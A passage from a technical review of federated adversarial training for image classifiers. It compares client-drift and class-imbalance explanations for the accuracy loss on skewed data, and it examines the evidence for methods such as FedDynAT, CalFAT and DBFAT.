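PGD makes step 3 abrupt because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose two clients train a two-input classifier like the one used earlier to illustrate attacks. After some local training, one client's weights are 1 and 0.2, and the other's are 1 and -0.1. Both attack a class A input of (0.5, 0.5) with a limit of 0.2. The first client lowers both values and trains on (0.3, 0.3). The second lowers the first value, raises the second and trains on (0.3, 0.7). A modest difference in one weight has made the second values differ by 0.4, the most the limit allows.

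This makes step 3 plausible but doesn't establish step 4, because adversarial training tends to shrink weights that an attacker can exploit. That could bring the two clients' models closer together again.

### More local epochs, lower robust accuracy

More local training lowered accuracy in most of the tests. After 50 rounds with five clients, plain federated adversarial training (which Shah and colleagues call FedAvgAT) reached 27.8% robust accuracy on NIN with 20 local epochs and 24.5% with 50. On EMNIST, going from 5 local epochs to 20 lowered natural accuracy from 80% to 74.1% and robust accuracy from 53.3% to 47%. VGG-9 was less sensitive, with robust accuracy falling from 31.3% with 20 epochs to 30.6% with 50.

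These comparisons hold the number of rounds fixed, so the runs with more local epochs also trained on each image more often. That could explain part of the difference, because robust accuracy falls late in training even on pooled data. Two of the NIN runs allow a fairer comparison. One trained for 800 rounds of one local epoch, or 800 passes over the data, and reached 67.5% natural and 36% robust accuracy. The other trained for 50 rounds of 20 local epochs, or 1,000 passes, and reached 67.1% and 27.8%. With about the same amount of training, averaging less often left natural accuracy almost unchanged but lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points. This is probably the paper's best evidence for this view.

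The training curves are less conclusive. With 5 or 20 local epochs, robust accuracy rose quickly to nearly the level that one local epoch reached after 800 rounds, and then fell. Shah and colleagues cite earlier findings that only adversarial examples from late in training have much effect on the final model, so drift would do little damage before then. Robust overfitting would produce the same rise and fall, but they don't discuss it. A client that makes 20 passes over its own 10,000 images between rounds of averaging may overfit them, and keeping the best saved model would then recover much of the lost accuracy.

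Zhu and colleagues found that drift, the distance between the clients' weights and the averaged model, grows during training. On CIFAR-10, with ten local epochs in every round, it rose from 11.56 after 10 rounds to 23.49 after 100. They also found that drift grows with the strength of the attack.

### Measuring drift with SVCCA

Shah and colleagues measured drift by what the clients' networks compute instead of by their weights. They used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) devised to compare two layers of neural networks.

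Each neuron gives one number for every image, so over a whole dataset it becomes a long list of numbers. A layer is a set of such lists. SVCCA finds the combinations of neurons that account for 99% of the variation in each layer and drops the rest, which is mostly noise. It then looks for the linear transformations that line the two layers up as closely as possible and computes a correlation ρ for each matched pair of directions. The score is the average:

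$$\bar{\rho}=\frac{1}{\min(m_1,m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the sizes of the two layers. A score of 1 means the layers carry the same information, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. If one network has two neurons with outputs a and b, and another has neurons with outputs a + b and a − b, the score is 1, because a linear transformation turns one pair into the other.

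Shah and colleagues compared the NIN models of two of the five clients. Longer local training made the models less alike, with much lower similarity scores after 50 local epochs than after 20. With 50 local epochs, adversarial training generally gave lower similarity scores than ordinary training, most clearly in the layers near the output. The first four layers, which Shah and colleagues describe as extracting general features, drifted little in any of the tests.

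These measurements support the claim that more local epochs and adversarial training both increase drift, but they don't show how much the drift lowers accuracy. The paper has no SVCCA scores for one local epoch, the setting of its main results table, and it shows its other scores only as graphs for one pair of clients.

SVCCA can also miss differences that matter for averaging. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different random starting weights and found nearly identical directions in them, yet averaging networks that started from different weights works badly. So although a low SVCCA score is good evidence of drift, averaging can still fail when the score is high.

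### The cost in rounds

Averaging more often is the obvious way to counter drift, but adversarial training already needs more rounds than ordinary training. With five clients, non-IID data and one local epoch, ordinary training of NIN converged within 300 rounds, while adversarial training took about 800. With ten clients, adversarial training had not converged after 1,400 rounds.

Clients train locally for long periods so that they can communicate less often. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) calls local training one of the most useful ingredients of federated learning, and notes that its communication savings long lacked a satisfying theoretical explanation. In some settings, long local training barely reduces accuracy. In a non-adversarial experiment in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*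 (2026), training with 16 local epochs needed 125 rounds, compared with 2,000 for one local epoch. Accuracy was 87.8% with 16 local epochs and 88.3% with two. That method trains models for particular clients instead of one model for everybody, so it may tolerate drift better, but the result is consistent with the NIN comparison, in which less frequent averaging did little harm to natural accuracy.

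### FedDynAT

Shah and colleagues' remedy, Federated Dynamic Adversarial Training (FedDynAT), penalises drift and reduces the number of local epochs as training goes on.

The penalty comes from FedCurv, which Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, designed for ordinary federated learning. They adapted it from work on networks that learn one task after another and forget the earlier ones. In that work, a network learning a new task pays a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old one. Shoham and colleagues treated each client's data as a task. In round t, client k minimises its own loss plus a penalty:

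$$L_k(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{j\neq k}(\theta-\hat\theta_{t-1,j})^{T}\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat{\mathcal I}_{t-1,j})\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{t-1,j})$$

θ denotes the weights that client k is training, and $\hat\theta_{t-1,j}$ the weights that client j returned in the previous round. The term $\mathrm{diag}(\hat{\mathcal I}_{t-1,j})$ holds the Fisher information for each weight, which is large when a small change in that weight alters client j's predictions a lot. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

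Suppose λ is 1 and client j returned 0.4 for some weight. If client j's Fisher information for that weight is 5, moving the weight to 1.0 adds 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 to client k's loss. If the Fisher information is 0.1, the same move adds 0.036. Client k can therefore adapt the weights that the other clients don't depend on, while keeping the rest close to the values those clients returned.

Shah and colleagues call adversarial training with this penalty FedCurvAT. With a fixed number of local epochs, the penalty improved NIN most. With ten clients and 50 local epochs, it raised NIN's robust accuracy after 50 rounds from 21.7% to 30.7%, and natural accuracy from 60.5% to 60.9%. On VGG-9 with 20 local epochs, it left robust accuracy unchanged with five clients and slightly lowered it with ten. The penalty also needs tuning. Shah and colleagues searched values of λ from 0 to 100, chose 5 for NIN and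 0.01 for EMNIST with two clients, and used larger values with more clients or more local epochs.

The second part sets the number of local epochs in round t:

$$E_t=\left\lceil E_0\,\gamma_E^{\lfloor t/F_E\rfloor}\right\rceil$$

$E_0$ is the starting number, $\gamma_E$ the decay rate, and $F_E$ the number of rounds between reductions. The inner brackets round down and the outer ones round up, so a client always trains for at least one epoch. With a start of 50 and a decay of 0.5 every 5 rounds, the schedule is:

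| Rounds | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 | 31 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local epochs | 50 | 25 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

This comes to 575 passes over the data in 100 rounds, compared with 800 passes in 800 rounds at one local epoch per round. The clients train for long stretches early on, when drift does little harm, and average their models often near the end. Ordinary federated learning already had similar methods, and *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) lists several that adjust the amount of local training to progress or to differences in the data.

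### What FedDynAT recovers

Shah and colleagues compared FedDynAT with plain federated adversarial training at one local epoch, on non-IID data (natural / robust, in per cent):

| Network | Clients | FedDynAT | Rounds | FedAvgAT, one local epoch | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 5 | 66.8 / 35.9 | 100 | 67.5 / 36 | 800 |
| NIN | 10 | 62.6 / 33.3 | 100 | 52.7 / 31.2 | 1,400, not converged |
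| VGG-9 | 5 | 69.1 / 35.6 | 50 | 69 / 35.7 | 300 |
| VGG-9 | 10 | 65 / 32.7 | 50 | 57.6 / 33.9 | 900, not converged |
| EMNIST | 5 | 83.5 / 58 | 50 | 83.5 / 58 | 150 |
| EMNIST | 10 | 82.5 / 56.5 | 100 | 82.5 / 56.5 | 250 |

With five clients, FedDynAT reached about the same accuracy in a third to an eighth of the rounds, but it remained less accurate than centralised training. On NIN with five clients, the gap was 8.2 points in natural accuracy and 6.1 in robust accuracy, almost the same as with one local epoch. With ten clients, the gaps were 12.4 and 8.7 points. On EMNIST, the robust gap was still 14 points with five clients. FedDynAT thus removes the additional accuracy loss from long local training, but not the loss already present with one local epoch.

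Most of the benefit seems to come from the schedule. On NIN with five clients and 50 rounds, Shah and colleagues found that the schedule with plain averaging and no penalty reached 34.8% robust accuracy, compared with 35.3% for FedDynAT and 27.8% for plain training with a fixed number of local epochs. Natural accuracy was 66.5%, 66.6% and 67.1% respectively. With ten clients, the penalty added more, raising robust accuracy by 2.5 points. With five clients and 100 rounds, plain training reached 35% robust accuracy, close to FedDynAT's 35.9%, but its natural accuracy was 1.9 points lower. The baselines might also have reached higher robust accuracy with a different number of local epochs, because Shah and colleagues chose that number by natural accuracy.

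FedDynAT reduces communication by less than it reduces rounds. In Shoham and colleagues' implementation, FedCurv sends two extra sets of numbers in each direction, both as large as the model, so each round carries three times the traffic of FedAvg. For NIN with five clients, 100 rounds of FedDynAT send as much data as 300 rounds of plain averaging. Plain averaging needed 800 rounds, so the saving is a factor of 2.7 instead of 8. For EMNIST with five clients, 50 rounds send as much data as the 150 rounds they replace, and with ten clients FedDynAT sends more data than plain training. Using the schedule without the penalty avoids the extra traffic, and on EMNIST it did about as well as FedDynAT.

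### Tests by other groups

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of local epochs on CIFAR-10 with NIN, five clients and the same split. Reducing it from ten to one raised natural accuracy by only 0.16 points, and robust accuracy by 0.60 points under PGD-20 and 1.64 under CW. Robust accuracy still fell late in training with a single local epoch, so long local training can't be the whole cause. Zhu and colleagues concluded that fewer local epochs reduce the ordinary drift without addressing the underlying problem.

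The test may understate the benefit of short local training. Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, whereas Shah and colleagues needed about 800 for training with one local epoch to converge. The run with one local epoch did slightly better despite having a tenth as much training as the run it was compared with, and a longer run might have widened the difference.

Local epochs also play a minor role in a theoretical analysis by Ding, An and colleagues (2024), *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, which derived upper bounds on the difference between a model's performance on training data and on new data. The terms involving the number of local epochs were small enough to leave out, while those for differences between clients and the strength of the attack remained. But the bounds require the learning rate to shrink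 in proportion as the number of local epochs grows, so a client that trains ten times as long takes steps a tenth as large. This limits how far a model can move in a round, which prevents much of the drift. Shah and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so the two results don't conflict.

### Cheaper rounds since 2025

Recent work has tried to reduce the communication in each round, which weakens the reason for long local training. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tune large pretrained image models on the clients. They freeze the pretrained weights and train small added matrices (LoRA-FA), and the clients send only those matrices. For one vision transformer (ViT-B), this cuts the trainable parameters from 84.84 million to 1.04 million, so fifteen rounds send fewer numbers in each direction than a single copy of the full model. Each client keeps its own final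 classification layer. In preliminary tests with five local epochs, this beat averaging all the parameters, which Qi and colleagues attribute to drift. The method suits transformers better than older networks. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA-FA gave 46.73% robust accuracy, against 54.36% with full training. Because every client gets its own model, the results don't directly measure the accuracy gap between federated and centralised training.

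*SafeLM* (2026) includes a comparison in which federated clients do adversarial training on language models and send compressed updates using signSGD, which keeps only the sign of each change. On AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial language tests, this lowered natural accuracy from 85.1% to 84.7% and robust accuracy from 74.2% to 73.8%. The full SafeLM system cut total traffic by 96.9%, from 129.15 to 4.05 gigabytes, and needed 289 rounds, compared with 287 for uncompressed FedAvg. If compression works this well for adversarial training generally, clients could average much more often.

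Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) also attribute the loss of accuracy on non-IID data to diverging weights, but they address it by changing the data. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, they trained a modified ResNet-18 for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10. With one class per client, natural accuracy was 10.97%, about the same as guessing. When every client also received 500 shared images of each class, it rose to 67.42%. Their robust accuracy figures are hard to interpret. With ten IID clients, accuracy under PGD was 77% while natural accuracy was only 66.23%, although an attack should not make a model more accurate. Sharing images also requires someone to give up data, which Shoham and colleagues consider unacceptable in many federated settings.

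## The view that unbalanced classes on each client are the cause

Shah and colleagues' models lost up to 14 points of robust accuracy on skewed data, even with one local epoch per round, and almost nothing on IID data. Two papers that share two authors attribute such drops to the skew itself. Chen and colleagues argue that a client with too many images of one class learns a different rule from the other clients, however much data it has. Their method, CalFAT (calibrated federated adversarial training), changes the loss function to prevent this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, argue that unbalanced classes bias each client's decision boundary, the line between inputs that a model assigns to different classes. Their method, DBFAT (decision boundary based federated adversarial training), gives more weight to images near that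 line and keeps each client's outputs close to the global model's.

### Why clients with different classes learn different rules

Suppose one client's photographs are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and another's are 10% cats and 90% dogs. Both receive the same blurred photograph, which is as typical of cats as of dogs. Given its own data, the first client should assign a probability of 0.9 to the photograph being a cat, and the second should assign 0.1.

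Bayes' formula gives the general rule:

$$p_i(y\mid x)=\frac{p_i(y)\,p_i(x\mid y)}{p_i(x)}$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is the share of class y on client i, and $p_i(x\mid y)$ is how likely image x is among that client's images of class y. The denominator $p_i(x)$ is how likely x is among all the client's images, which is the numerator added up over every class. Under label skew, $p_i(y)$ differs between clients while $p_i(x\mid y)$ does not, so the class probabilities $p_i(y\mid x)$ must differ for some images. Chen and colleagues prove this by supposing that clients i and u have the same class probabilities. Cancelling the shared term $p(x\mid y)$ leaves $p_i(x)/p_i(y)=p_u(x)/p_u(y)$ for every image x. Adding this up over all images gives $1/p_i(y)=1/p_u(y)$, so the two clients would hold the same share of class y, which contradicts the skew.

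Ordinary cross-entropy trains a model to output its own client's class probabilities, so clients with different probabilities end up with different models. Chen and colleagues measure the spread of the m clients' weights by their variance:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\lVert\theta_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j\Big\rVert^2$$

Their first proposition is that under label skew s² approaches a constant above zero as the clients' datasets grow, so more data on each client doesn't eliminate the differences between the clients' models.

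The proof relies on a classical theorem that maximum-likelihood estimates approach the true parameters as data accumulates. The theorem applies only if the network can represent each client's class probabilities exactly, each client finds the best possible weights, and only one set of weights is correct. Real networks don't meet the last condition, since swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Clients that train for one epoch per round don't find the best weights either. The proposition is therefore safer to read as a claim about what the clients' models tend towards.

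The proof does not cover two steps in the explanation. The first is that averaging dissimilar models harms the global model, for which Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work. The second is the link to adversarial training, because the proposition does not involve adversarial examples and applies equally to ordinary federated learning. For this link, they cite findings that adversarially trained models are much more accurate on some classes than on others, and that unbalanced data makes this worse for the rare classes.

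### The calibrated loss

CalFAT splits the class probabilities into a part that all clients share and a part that each client can count. The shared part is $p(x\mid y)$, which label skew leaves alone. Chen and colleagues let the network's output for class y, $f^y_\theta(x)$, stand for its logarithm. The other part is the client's own class share, which it estimates as

$$\pi_i^y=\frac{n_i^y}{n_i}+\delta$$

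where $n_i^y$ is the number of its images in class y, $n_i$ its total, and δ a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when a class is missing. Substituting both into Bayes' formula gives the calibrated cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell_{cce}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(f^{y}_\theta(\tilde x)+\log\pi_i^{y}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{C}\exp\big(f^{l}_\theta(\tilde x)+\log\pi_i^{l}\big)}$$

Here C is the number of classes. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the adversarial image $\tilde x$, except that the client adds the log of each class's frequency to the network's output for that class.

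If 90% of a client's images belong to one class and 10% to another, and the network gives both classes the same output, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.69 on every image. Calibration changes the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which raises the loss on a rare-class image to 2.30 and lowers the loss on a common-class image to 0.11.

For each image, the gradient pushes up the output of the image's own class by one minus the probability that the loss assigns to that class. With ordinary cross-entropy, 100 images on this client give 90 pushes of 0.5 towards the common class and 10 pushes of 0.5 towards the rare one, a total of 45 against 5, so the network moves towards predicting the common class for every image. With calibration, the totals are 90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9, which cancel. The class counts then no longer move the network towards either class, and it learns only from the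 differences between the images.

Adding the log of the class frequency lowers a rare class's score inside the loss, so the network has to raise its own output for that class to compensate. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as giving higher scores to minority classes. The log frequency is added only in the loss, so the model that the server collects doesn't contain any client's class frequencies.

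The second proposition is that s² approaches zero when clients train this way, because they now all estimate the same $p(x\mid y)$. It relies on the assumptions of the first and also has a practical problem, because a client with no pictures of trucks cannot learn what trucks look like, however many other pictures it has. Calibration still helps such a client. Under ordinary cross-entropy, every picture of something else pushes the truck output down. Calibration with a truck share of only δ almost removes that push, so local training mostly preserves what the global model had learned about trucks.

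Chen and colleagues also calibrate the attack. They use PGD to search for the change to an image that moves the model's calibrated probabilities furthest from those it gives for the original, without using the label. They train only on adversarial images, whereas Zizzo and colleagues mixed in unchanged ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, PGD-20 accuracy was 41.64% when all the training images were adversarial and 37.31% when half were.

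### What calibration gained

The main tests used five clients, a Dirichlet split with β = 0.1, 150 rounds and one local epoch per round. All clients took part in every round. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Each figure is the mean of five runs (plain FAT, then CalFAT, in per cent):

| Dataset | Natural | PGD-20 | CW |
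|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96, 64.69 | 26.74, 31.12 | 24.38, 24.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.96, 44.57 | 14.67, 15.21 | 11.67, 12.01 |
| ImageNet subset | 30.87, 49.89 | 18.40, 19.97 | 16.07, 17.42 |
| SVHN | 19.55, 84.15 | 19.52, 41.68 | 19.68, 31.66 |

On CIFAR-10, CalFAT's calibration raised natural accuracy by 17.73 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 4.38 points, but it added only 0.31 points under CW and 0.44 under AutoAttack. Because the PGD-20 gain nearly disappears under these other attacks, it may come partly from the shape of the loss that PGD maximises. MixFAT, the mixture of attacked and unchanged images from Zizzo and colleagues, reached 53.35% natural and 26.27% PGD-20 accuracy, so it recovered some natural accuracy but no robustness. On every dataset except SVHN, the calibrated model is much better on ordinary images and only slightly more robust.

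Plain FAT failed on SVHN, scoring about 19.5% on natural images and the same under PGD-20 and CW. A model that gave one answer to almost every picture would score about the same, since about a fifth of the SVHN test images show the digit 1. MixFAT and one other baseline also scored near 20%. CalFAT is more fairly compared with the best baseline, FedGAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. FedGAIRAT reached 58.41% natural and 36.69% PGD-20 accuracy, and CalFAT beat it by 25.74 and 4.99 points.

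Chen and colleagues report no centralised run, but they tested plain FAT and CalFAT on IID CIFAR-10 data. Plain FAT reached 75.89% natural and 42.16% PGD-20 accuracy, and CalFAT reached 74.23% and 44.68%. If the network was the same as in the main tests, which they don't specify, skew lowered natural accuracy by 28.93 points for plain FAT and 9.54 for CalFAT, and PGD-20 accuracy by 15.42 and 13.56. Calibration would then have prevented most of the loss in natural accuracy but very little of the loss in robustness. On IID data the log frequencies are nearly equal, so they change almost nothing, and CalFAT performed like TRADES, a centralised method with a similar attack, which scored 74.29% and 44.35%.

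The choice of network mattered almost as much as the loss. On the much larger ResNet-18, plain FAT reached 65.48% natural accuracy on the skewed data, slightly more than CalFAT reached on the small default network. CalFAT reached 76.73% natural accuracy on ResNet-18. Its PGD-20 accuracy there was 47.85%, against 30.04% for plain FAT, a much larger gain in robustness than on the small network.

More clients made everything worse:

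| Clients | Plain FAT, natural | CalFAT, natural | Plain FAT, PGD-20 | CalFAT, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.96% | 64.69% | 26.74% | 31.12% |
| 20 | 29.38% | 60.26% | 18.19% | 24.32% |
| 50 | 27.73% | 49.86% | 16.98% | 18.79% |
| 100 | 23.86% | 40.69% | 15.37% | 16.19% |

Chen and colleagues give CalFAT's natural accuracy with 100 clients as 41.23% in their text, slightly higher than in their table. With 100 clients, each has 500 images on average, and the propositions guarantee matching models only when every client has unlimited data. Chen and colleagues aim the method at a handful of institutions with powerful computers, where five clients is a reasonable number, but the results are much less encouraging for a network of phones.

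Accuracy didn't rise steadily as the classes became more even. CalFAT's natural accuracy was 61.00% at β = 0.05, 71.55% at 0.2 and 69.95% at 0.3. With only five clients, random splits can differ a lot, so a difference of a point or two between settings may be due to the split. The standard deviations across the five main runs are mostly between 0.05 and 0.2 points, which suggests that those runs reused the same split and so don't capture this variation.

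### Evidence that class imbalance is the mechanism

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues gave five clients the same well-trained model, let each train for one epoch on its own CIFAR-10 data, and tested each client's model on all ten classes before any averaging. With FedGAIRAT, one client's model correctly classified 99.72% of trucks, 56.13% of horses, and less than 5% of every other class. The five clients' average natural accuracies ranged from 14.97% to 29.23%. With CalFAT, they ranged from 56.60% to 61.03%, and no class fell to zero on any client. A single epoch on skewed data was enough for a good model to lose its accuracy on most classes, and calibration largely prevented this.

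Chen and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, and removing the calibrated loss lowered accuracy more than removing the calibrated attack. With β = 0.2, the full method reached 71.54% natural and 29.36% PGD-20 accuracy. Without the calibrated attack, the figures were 70.60% and 27.18%. Without the calibrated loss, they were 63.49% and 20.37%. That last figure is about eight points below the 28.59% that plain FAT reached on the same kind of split.

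The loss also helped when Chen and colleagues added it to other methods. It raised plain FAT from 46.96% to 63.91% natural accuracy and from 26.74% to 30.72% under PGD-20, close to the results of the full CalFAT. Researchers had already developed similar losses for datasets in which a few classes have most of the images, and one of them, LogitAdj, inspired CalFAT. LogitAdj raised plain FAT's natural accuracy to 59.79%, achieving about three quarters of the gain from CalFAT's loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that their own loss suits federated training better but don't explain why.

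Class imbalance and client drift overlap as explanations, because skewed classes are one reason why clients' losses have different minima, but they lead to different remedies. Chen and colleagues replaced FedAvg with two algorithms designed to limit drift, FedProx and SCAFFOLD. FedProx penalises a client for moving its weights away from the global model. SCAFFOLD, from Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects each local step for the difference between the client's direction and that of the clients as a whole.

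| Algorithm | Plain FAT (natural / PGD-20) | CalFAT (natural / PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.96 / 26.74 | 64.69 / 31.12 |
| FedProx | 49.57 / 28.48 | 66.32 / 32.79 |
| SCAFFOLD | 49.52 / 27.46 | 67.16 / 32.94 |

Limiting drift in general with FedProx added about 2.6 points of natural accuracy to plain FAT, while correcting the class imbalance with CalFAT added almost 18. For natural accuracy, this supports Chen and colleagues' view. The difference is smaller for accuracy under PGD-20, which rose by 1.74 points with FedProx and 4.38 with CalFAT. The clients trained for one local epoch, so drift from long local training had little time to build up, and the results might differ at 20 epochs.

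### Five losses and four federated algorithms

Zhang and colleagues began with a broader comparison. They trained every combination of five adversarial training losses and four federated algorithms on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Robust accuracy is the average over FGSM, PGD, CW and MIM, a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. With FedAvg, the results were as follows (natural / robust, in per cent):

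| Loss | What each client trains on | IID | Non-IID | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Altered images | 57.99 / 31.95 | 46.84 / 26.79 | 11.15 / 5.16 |
| ALP | Altered images, plus a penalty if the outputs on the original and altered image differ | 62.81 / 31.84 | 56.16 / 28.78 | 6.65 / 3.06 |
| TRADES | Original images, plus a similar penalty on the probabilities | 64.94 / 32.93 | 60.94 / 27.06 | 4.00 / 5.87 |
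| MMA | The altered image if the model gets the original right, otherwise the original | 65.14 / 30.29 | 59.69 / 28.64 | 5.45 / 1.65 |
| AVMixup | Blends of original and altered images with softened labels | 66.14 / 32.27 | 61.17 / 28.56 | 4.97 / 3.71 |

When the data became skewed, plain PGD training lost the most natural accuracy and TRADES the least. Their robust accuracies fell by similar amounts, so TRADES seems to protect only natural accuracy. A large part of the drop in natural accuracy from skew therefore depends on which adversarial loss the clients use, and a study that tests only plain PGD training will make federation look less accurate than it can be.

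The federated algorithm made much less difference. For plain PGD training on non-IID data, natural accuracy was 46.84% with FedAvg, 48.03% with FedProx, 46.95% with FedNova (which corrects for clients taking different numbers of steps) and 42.44% with SCAFFOLD. With TRADES, the four algorithms were within 1.52 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their method on FedAvg. SCAFFOLD raised accuracy in Chen and colleagues' test but lowered it here, possibly because only a tenth of the clients took part in each round and the rest had outdated corrections.

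The advantage TRADES had in Zhang's experiments did not appear in Chen and colleagues' main test, where TRADES with FedAvg reached 46.06% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, just below plain FAT's 46.96%. Chen and colleagues used a more skewed split (β = 0.1, against 0.5 for Zhang's Dirichlet splits) and five clients instead of 100. TRADES also has a setting that trades natural against robust accuracy, and a different value could explain some of the gap between the papers. On SVHN, TRADES did far better than plain FAT, which had collapsed.

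### How DBFAT works

Zhang and colleagues tested a randomly chosen client on non-IID data and found that both its natural and its robust accuracy were lower on its rare classes than on its common ones. Their conjecture for why adversarial training makes this worse is that a client with few pictures of horses also generates few adversarial horses, and adversarial images take more epochs to fit than ordinary ones, so the model trains too little on the hardest examples. The clients' decision boundaries become biased, and averaging the clients' models makes their performance more uneven. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they give no proof.

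DBFAT changes each client's training in two ways. It gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, which it finds by counting the PGD steps needed to fool the model. If image i in a batch of m images needs $d_i$ steps, its weight is

$$\rho_i=1-\frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}d_j}$$

For example, images that need 2, 3 and 5 steps have weights 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The formula doesn't refer to classes, but a client's model tends to be least confident on its rare classes, so images from those classes should need fewer steps and get more weight.

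For the same ratio of steps, the effect is much weaker in a batch of a normal size than in a batch of three. If 31 images in a batch of 32 need 5 steps each and the last needs 20, the weights are 0.97 for each of the 31 and 0.89 for the last. The image that is four times as hard to fool therefore has a weight about 8% lower than the others.

The other change is a penalty that keeps the client's model close to the global one. The client's full loss is the weighted cross-entropy plus

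$$\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(f^{loc}(x^{adv})\,\|\,f^{glo}(x)\big)$$

where $f^{loc}$ is the client's model, $f^{glo}$ the global model that the server sent out, and β a constant (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Suppose the global model thinks a picture is a dog with probability 0.6, and a client with mostly cats thinks that the altered picture is a dog with probability 0.3. The penalty is then 0.18β. TRADES has a similar term but compares the client's model with itself. DBFAT uses the global model as the reference because it combines information from all the clients and should be less biased than any one of them.

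FedDynAT also uses a penalty to limit drift, but its penalty restrains the weights, whereas DBFAT's restrains the outputs. DBFAT's penalty needs no extra communication, since every client already receives the global model. Changing its strength, β, shifts the balance between natural and robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, β = 2, the value that Zhang and colleagues chose, gave 75.59% natural and 47.83% robust accuracy, while β = 4 gave 81.73% and 37.36%.

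### DBFAT's results and a baseline that failed

In the main comparison on non-IID CIFAR-10, all methods used FedAvg (natural / PGD-20, in per cent):

| Method | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 58.75 / 26.11 | 15.27 / 13.00 |
| ALP | 63.23 / 28.49 | 32.91 / 20.19 |
| TRADES | 68.58 / 25.49 | 46.30 / 22.05 |
| AVMixup | 70.28 / 26.34 | 48.23 / 24.25 |
| DBFAT | 72.21 / 29.03 | 52.24 / 27.02 |

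On non-IID data, DBFAT beat the best alternative by 4.01 points in natural accuracy and 2.77 points in PGD-20 accuracy. Its natural accuracy was still 19.97 points lower on non-IID data than on IID data, but its PGD-20 accuracy was only 2.01 points lower.

The non-IID results are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison. Plain PGD training scored 46.84% there but 15.27% here, not far above guessing, so DBFAT's 37-point lead over it is a lead over a run that failed. Its IID results were nearly the same in both comparisons (57.99% and 58.75%). Zhang and colleagues used several non-IID splits, including one that gives each client a fixed number of classes, and may have used a harsher one for the main comparison.

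Much of DBFAT's improvement also appears on IID data, which has no class imbalance to correct. It beat plain PGD training by 13.46 points of natural accuracy on this data. If DBFAT worked mainly by correcting skewed classes, it should help little there. The comparison with the global model's outputs therefore probably helps as the TRADES penalty does, by keeping predictions on attacked images close to sensible predictions on ordinary ones.

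In the ablation, however, re-weighting seems to matter more than the penalty, even though its weights hardly differ in a batch of ordinary size. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 52.16% natural and 27.80% average robust accuracy, compared with 48.44% and 25.89% without re-weighting, and 51.04% and 26.84% without the penalty. If these runs used the same split as the main comparison, re-weighting alone raised the natural accuracy of plain PGD training from 15.27% to 51.04%, which is difficult to believe of weights mostly between 0.9 and 1. If they used the milder split from the grid, the rise was from 46.84% to 51.04%, which is plausible. A run with both parts removed would settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

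DBFAT's lead was smaller on larger datasets. On CIFAR-100 it reached 48.31% natural and 24.47% PGD-20 accuracy, against 46.64% and 23.56% for AVMixup. On Tiny-ImageNet it led TRADES by 0.43 points in natural accuracy and 0.68 points in PGD-20 accuracy.

### When a class looks different at different clients

CalFAT's theory assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, is the same at every client. If it differs, correcting for class counts can't remove the difference. Two clinics with different scanners can hold equal numbers of fractures and still learn different models, and the calibrated loss won't correct for this. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of data to future work, along with clients that hold different amounts of data. Their Dirichlet splits include some variation in the amount of data but don't isolate its effect.

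DBFAT doesn't rely on this assumption. It uses a step count and the global model's outputs, neither of which is calculated from class frequencies, so in principle it could also help when clients use different scanners or cameras. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, because their non-IID splits also varied only the classes. The FE-MNIST handwriting data that Zizzo and colleagues used would be an obvious test for both methods.

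### Successors since 2024

Yu Qiao and co-authors at Kyung Hee University have published a series of methods that build on calibration. *Towards Robust Federated Learning via Logits Calibration on Non-IID Data* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2024) describes the earliest, FedALC, which multiplies each class's output by a weight instead of adding a constant. FedALC recomputes the weight for every batch.

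They describe the weight as the inverse square root of the class's frequency, which favours rare classes, but their formula divides the number of images in the class by the square root of the batch size, which favours common ones. In a batch of 32 with 25 cats and one dog, the description gives weights of 1.13 for cats and 5.66 for dogs, while the formula gives 4.42 and 0.18. Multiplying an output by a weight also has a different effect from adding to it, since a large weight raises a positive output and lowers a negative one.

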